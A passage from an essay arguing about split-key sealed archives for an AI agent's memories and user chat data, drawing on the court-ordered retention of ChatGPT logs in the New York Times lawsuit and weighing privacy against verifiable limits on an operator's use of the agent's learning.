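Split keys also make delayed destruction easier to confirm. Suppose the operator seals Alice's memories on day 30 and the parties agree to keep them for six months. Around day 213, the auditor destroys its share. If only two shares exist, this makes the archive unreadable. If a court orders preservation before then, the parties can delay destruction of only the relevant records. The final terms in New York are a partial model, because the continuing duty to preserve data covers only accounts linked to listed domains.

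### The objection that somebody can reopen the archive

Critics of sealed archives can point to other records in the New York case. In January 2026, Stein confirmed that OpenAI had to hand over the 20 million chats in anonymised form, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Two months later, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls intended to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats, but outsiders can now read conversations whose users never expected it. Lightcap promised not to hand over the separately stored deleted data "at this time", which leaves open whether OpenAI will hand it over later. The Decoder also reports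 OpenAI's warning that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, creates new risks of a data breach.

With a limit on learning, the danger is instead that the operator could later abandon the limit. If it had only put six months of notes and skills out of the agent's reach, it could reload them in an afternoon, whereas the agent would have to learn them again if they had been destroyed.

Supporters of archives can reply that an auditor can detect when one is reopened, because reopening it requires the auditor's share of the key, leaves a record, and changes the agent's later outputs. A promise to destroy everything can't be checked in the same way, because a cheating operator may have a hidden copy. A ban on archives would therefore bind mainly honest operators, and courts and investigators would lose the archived records.

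This reply is convincing for a limit on learning as long as someone outside the operator's control holds a share of the key that is needed to open the archive. Without that share, an operator that leaves the agreement can't use the archive, though it could still use a hidden copy. The reply is much weaker for privacy, because by the time Alice learns that someone has opened the archive, that person may have read her data, and she can't change a medical diagnosis the way she can change a door code. An archive of personal data should therefore contain only what a specific legal duty requires, and the auditor should destroy its share of the key as soon as that duty ends.
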